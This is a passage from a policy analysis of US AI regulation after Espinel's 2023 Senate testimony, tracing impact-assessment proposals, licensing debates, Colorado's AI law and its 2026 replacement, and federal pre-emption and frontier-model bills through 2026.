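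One common explanation for the growth of NEPA studies is that agencies add pages to protect themselves against lawsuits. Espinel proposed no penalties and no right to sue, so companies would have less reason to write 600 pages, but also less reason to do the assessment well. If Congress added serious enforcement to make the assessments more useful, they would probably also become longer and more expensive.

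The cost would burden small companies most, since a startup with one product may need nearly as much paperwork as a large company does for a similar product. Espinel suggested no exemption for them, but Strayer said that small businesses, and people experimenting without plans to sell anything, might have to meet a lower standard.

Cruz also asked Strayer how smaller businesses were reacting to the push for regulation, and attacked NEPA-style assessments in the same question. Strayer didn't mention the assessments. He replied that ITI mainly represents large companies, and that haphazard or overly broad rules would hurt everyone, especially small businesses. He warned against measures such as labeling whole sectors high-risk or letting regulators see source code, neither of which Espinel had proposed.

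### The think tanks' objections

Thierer shared Cruz's worry about delay and wrote about regulators "formally signing off" on audits and assessments, which again is not what Espinel asked for. His better point was that developers update some AI systems every week or even every day, so an assessment can be out of date before anyone finishes it. If a bank's loan-scoring software changes weekly, a yearly assessment describes one version out of about 52. Espinel would presumably answer that the company's risk management program keeps running between assessments, but she didn't say how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

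Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation asked why the law should single out AI. If a decision can seriously harm people, she argued, it should not matter whether a person or an algorithm makes it, and stricter rules for algorithms will discourage companies from using them even where they are better. This is a good reason not to assume that human loan officers are fair. But a biased loan officer affects the applicants at one bank, while a developer can sell the same biased model to hundreds of banks, which is a reason to check the model more carefully.

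Omaar preferred to judge companies by what their algorithms did. Regulators would set the penalty for harm according to whether the company had intended it or been negligent. A record of careful assessments could help a company defend itself, which would give companies some reason to do them voluntarily. Omaar also considered lending and employment decisions, two of Espinel's main examples, to be outside the subcommittee's scope, while Espinel had told the senators that their committee was well placed to write the law.

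Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that broad rules would cover spellcheckers and search engines, and that people would stop reading AI notices if nearly every product carried one. Espinel's proposal largely avoids these problems because it doesn't cover such everyday software. But Huddleston wanted regulation only for specific harms or uses that were certain or very likely to be "catastrophic or irreversible". Most of the decisions Espinel wanted to cover would probably fail that test. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a mortgage application, for example, the applicant can apply to another bank.

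## How did industry positions figure in the Senate debate, and what became of her proposal?

In 2023, AI companies proposed two kinds of AI law to the Senate. Some wanted rules for particular uses of AI, as Espinel did. Others wanted licensing, which would require companies to get a government permit before developing or releasing certain AI systems.

Both ideas came up on 16 May, four months before Espinel testified, in the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government might combine licensing with testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For higher-risk uses, she wanted companies to conduct impact assessments that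 included tests for bias, and to attest that they had done so.

Montgomery's position was very close to Espinel's. IBM was a BSA member, and both women sat on the same national advisory committee. Montgomery went further on one point, because she thought consumers should be able to reach a real person if they didn't want to deal with an AI system.

Licensing and use-based rules would cover different systems. A bank that scored loan applicants with a small model, well below any threshold for powerful AI, would need no license, but Espinel's proposal would require it to assess the system every year. The developer of a very powerful general-purpose model would need a license before release, even if nobody yet knew how customers would use it. Espinel's requirements would apply only once somebody used the model for something like scoring loan applicants.

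Licensing also lets an official block a model's release. That matters if the model could help with a cyberattack, because a developer that assesses its own model can still choose to release it. But the official needs a test that identifies dangerous models in advance, and a strict permit system favors companies that can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. OpenAI could probably manage that more easily than a startup could.

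### The Judiciary hearing on 12 September

The same Judiciary subcommittee met again while Espinel was testifying, as Duball and LaCasse describe in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its ranking member, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just circulated a framework for a law. In Miller's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal describes its main parts:

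- licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development;
- an independent oversight body with expertise in AI;
- measures to stop China, Russia and other adversaries from using AI against American interests;
- transparency, including watermarks, notices that AI is in use, and access to data for researchers;
- liability for companies whose products cause harm, with lawsuits by private individuals as well as government enforcement.

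Blumenthal called these "risk-based rules", wording similar to Espinel's, but he wanted to license the development of risky AI and let people sue over the results, two measures she had not asked for.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the framework. He wanted licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, an independent agency, and an emergency brake on any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Microsoft and IBM, two of BSA's best-known members, had therefore given the Senate different advice. They agreed on impact assessments, or at least on duties for both developers and deployers, but not on licensing, which BSA could hardly have asked for without contradicting IBM.

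William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more cautious. He said existing law already covered many uses of AI, though high-risk sectors could need stricter licensing and certification. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction". He also argued that no country or company controls a choke point for AI, since developers elsewhere can get the algorithms and other computing platforms. This is a problem for a license that applies only in the United States. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells chips to the companies that a license would slow down.

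Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the sharpest criticism of proposals like Espinel's. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary but "half measures". He said that companies turn such procedures into box-checking, and that no checklist can replace liability when AI harms somebody. Smith agreed that this was no time for half measures.

Weak compliance with New York City's hiring law gives Hartzog's argument some support. The hospital algorithm is partly evidence against it, because a company that honestly looked for the bias could have found it, and liability would have given the developer a stronger reason to look.

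### Did Congress defer to the companies?

On 13 September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI forums behind closed doors. Duball and LaCasse describe the guests as AI developers, leaders of big technology companies and civil society groups. Smith and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were on the list. Everyone present reportedly agreed that government should have a role in regulating AI.

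That agreement meant little, because "a role" for government could be as small as publishing voluntary guidance. Altman, Montgomery and Smith could all support one while disagreeing about whether government should license models.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, criticized Congress for deferring to companies. The witness lists offer some support for this criticism. Companies supplied two of the three witnesses at each of the Judiciary hearings, and trade associations supplied two of the four at Espinel's. Hawley seemed to share the concern, telling the executives that he had no doubt AI would benefit their companies and that Congress had earlier "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world".

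The companies could answer this kind of criticism by pointing to their testimony, in which they said they wanted Congress to bind them. Espinel said her members already had "very extensive" risk management programs and that Congress still needed to require such programs. But a company that already has a program gives up little if the law requires one, while its smaller competitors may have to build theirs from nothing. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is better evidence that senators hadn't simply copied the industry's wishes, because it would have let individuals sue AI companies.

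Espinel took her case to the House of Representatives on 18 October, where she testified to a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

On 15 November 2023, Thune introduced the bill he had been working on with Klobuchar. Hickenlooper and Luján, who had both questioned Espinel's panel, were among the first sponsors. Akin's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023) explains that the bill distinguished between developers and deployers and created separate categories for "high-impact" and "critical-impact" systems. The bill also required NIST to develop standards for tracing and detecting AI-generated content, which Gregory and Krishnan had wanted more than Espinel had.

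The bill contained versions of much of what Espinel had asked for, but combined them differently: risk assessments, transparency reports and certification by the companies themselves. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3312* (2024) defined high-impact systems by their use in decisions about housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare and insurance, nearly the same list as Espinel's. Companies deploying those systems would have had to file transparency reports. The bill required risk assessments and certification only for critical-impact systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure. A bank with loan-scoring software would therefore have had to report to the government, which Espinel hadn't asked for, without having to do the yearly assessment she had proposed.

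BSA still praised the bill's risk-based approach in *Bipartisan AI Bill Shows Growing Consensus on Countering Bias* (2023) and called the bill a sign of growing recognition that Congress needed to act. IBM went further and endorsed the bill. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, called the bill "thoughtful and practical" in a collection of quotes published by the Office of Sen. John Thune.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024. Thune's office, in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), presented it as a way to protect consumers and also "limit government intervention". Cantwell sent an amended version to the full Senate on 18 December. CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists no later action, and the bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Opposition to the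 idea probably wasn't the only reason it failed, since the bill had sponsors from both parties and support from large companies, and bills that reach the floor in the last days of a Congress have very little time to pass.

### Colorado passes a similar law

Colorado came much closer to Espinel's proposal. In May 2024 it enacted SB 205, which required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), a deployer would be legally presumed to have used such care if it met several conditions, including having a risk management program, completing an impact assessment and notifying consumers.

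BSA supported the general design of Colorado's Senate Bill 205. On 24 April, BSA (2024) wrote to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee to praise the bill's focus on high-risk uses, its risk management programs and its impact assessments. It also liked that only the attorney general could enforce the bill and that individuals couldn't sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill (*Senate Bill 205*, 2024).

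BSA did want changes, though, that would have weakened the bill. The bill covered decisions affecting a person's access to a service or its "availability, cost, or terms". BSA asked the legislators to cover only eligibility decisions that result in a company providing or denying the service. If a bank's software approved two similar borrowers but charged one a higher interest rate, the bill would have covered that decision, but BSA's version might not have, since both borrowers got their loans. BSA proposed the eligibility wording again in edits it sent to Colorado in December 2024.

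BSA also wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination. Under the bill, a developer that learned its system had discriminated would have to tell the attorney general and its other known customers. BSA objected that one customer's discriminatory use doesn't make every other use discriminatory. That is true when the customer caused the problem, but not when the flaw is built into the system, as it was in the hospital algorithm.

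Consumer advocates wanted to move the bill in the other direction. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the committee that key parts of it matched model legislation from Workday, a BSA member, "almost verbatim". It also objected that the bill covered only AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Vendors nearly always describe their products as tools that assist humans, so a company could decide that the law didn't apply and not disclose its use of AI. Companies could make the same argument under Espinel's word, "determine".

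After Colorado's legislature passed the bill, BSA again praised its assessments and programs in *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), but objected that parts of it still did not accurately reflect the roles of different companies. BSA then asked Congress for a national law on high-risk uses. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

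### Colorado changes its mind

SB 205 was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, legislators held a special session and considered replacing parts of it. BSA opposed the proposed amendment, which it said would extend the rules beyond AI to many other kinds of technology. Legislators instead postponed the law until June 2026. BSA called the delay "a constructive step" in a statement to Fox-Sowell (2025), in *BSA Applauds Colorado's Decision to Delay AI Act Enforcement*.

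*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) blamed the delay on intensive lobbying by business and technology groups, and warned that they would use the extra time to weaken or repeal the law. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed SB 205 before it took effect.

The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. It concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) listed what the state had removed:

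| | Espinel's proposal | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management program | Required | Required for deployers | Not required |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required | Required | Not required |
| Protection against discrimination | Existing law | New duty of reasonable care | Existing law |

BSA opposed the bill even though it contained fewer requirements. In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), BSA said the changes would move the law "in the wrong direction" and that it would rather have developers and deployers carry out "robust assessments".

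BSA worried mainly about liability. In its letter to a Colorado Senate committee, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), it warned that the bill could make developers liable under the state's anti-discrimination law for decisions their customers made. BSA preferred a duty of care with a specific list of actions a company could take to meet it. It did welcome the end of reporting to the attorney general.

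BSA takes the opposite side from Hartzog on procedure and liability here. A software seller can roughly predict its legal exposure if it only has to follow a checklist, but if it is liable for discriminatory results, it has to worry about what every customer does with its software. BSA's objection is fair when the customer causes the discrimination, but less so when the developer's design does.

The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, has challenged Colorado's rules in court. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that the state could not enforce the new law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The Federal Trade Commission was also dissatisfied with the new law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). SB 205 never took effect, so Colorado produced no evidence about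 whether its yearly assessments would have reduced discrimination.

### Washington tries to block state laws

By 2025 Congress was arguing about pre-emption, a question Espinel had left open, without having passed the national law she wanted.

Republicans tried to put a ten-year pause on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill. BSA (2025) said the pause addressed a worst case in which states passed conflicting laws that companies couldn't follow. The Senate removed the pause in July by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill to block state laws, as the Center for American Progress reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws,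 and BSA (2025) welcomed the order's call for a national approach.

In *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026), BSA argued that when Congress regulates a specific AI issue, it should displace state laws on that issue and leave other state laws alone. A federal law on the safety of the strongest models would then replace California's law on the same subject, but Colorado could still regulate hiring software unless Congress passed something like Espinel's 2023 proposal.

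BSA's priorities had also changed. Its example of an issue ready for Congress was the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and it suggested mandatory safety frameworks for their developers. In 2024 it had told Colorado that rules for general-purpose models were "not risk-based" because they singled out a technology instead of a use. BSA can reasonably say that weapons of mass destruction, which it mentioned in 2026, are a different problem from loan decisions. Its membership had changed too, and by May 2026 it included OpenAI.

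Espinel responded to the White House's March 2026 legislative framework in *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), where she again said that trust and wide adoption required clear national rules. She praised the framework's attention to fraud, worker training, access to training data, and testing tools. She did not mention impact assessments, although BSA was still recommending them in Colorado two months later.

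### The debate turns to the strongest models

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Most of its important duties would fall on developers of frontier models, which the draft identifies mainly by whether their training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

This is far from Espinel's proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, large developers would have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm and report serious safety incidents. Every six months, they would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to check their compliance and their handling of risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The outside checks resemble what Krishnan proposed, while Espinel had preferred to leave assessments to companies' own teams. McGuireWoods' *The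 Great American AI Act* (2026) says that businesses that use AI, such as a bank that bought a model to judge loan applications, would mostly have no new duties.

BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive", but wanted to comment on its auditing and reporting requirements, its definitions and its thresholds.

The draft would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so Colorado's law would mostly survive. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that rules on use can also affect development, because a law about hiring software may require its developer to test or document it before release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier models so far, but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. Jung (2026),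 in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that blocking state laws would take a deal between the parties even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

Bullock traced the change in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. The debate also changed in the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who had talked about online redlining in 2023, proposed a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cruz, who had compared mandatory assessments to environmental reviews, was by then the committee's chairman.

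Congress had not enacted Espinel's three requirements by December 2026. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish certain sexual images of people without their consent. Cruz sponsored it in the Senate. Pre-emption was still in dispute on 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025.

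### Europe's delay

Espinel warned that time was short, partly because of the EU's AI Act. The EU finished the Act but later postponed its duties for high-risk systems, the part closest to her proposal. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that some of these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and the rest from 2 August 2028.

The delay weakens one reason for Congress to hurry, since American companies have more time before they must meet those European duties. But Congress has still missed the chance to influence the original text, which Europe wrote without an American law for comparison. If Congress acts before the new dates, it could still give companies a competing model while they prepare to comply, and Europeans might learn from it. But an American law that covered only frontier models would give Europeans little to copy on hiring or loans.
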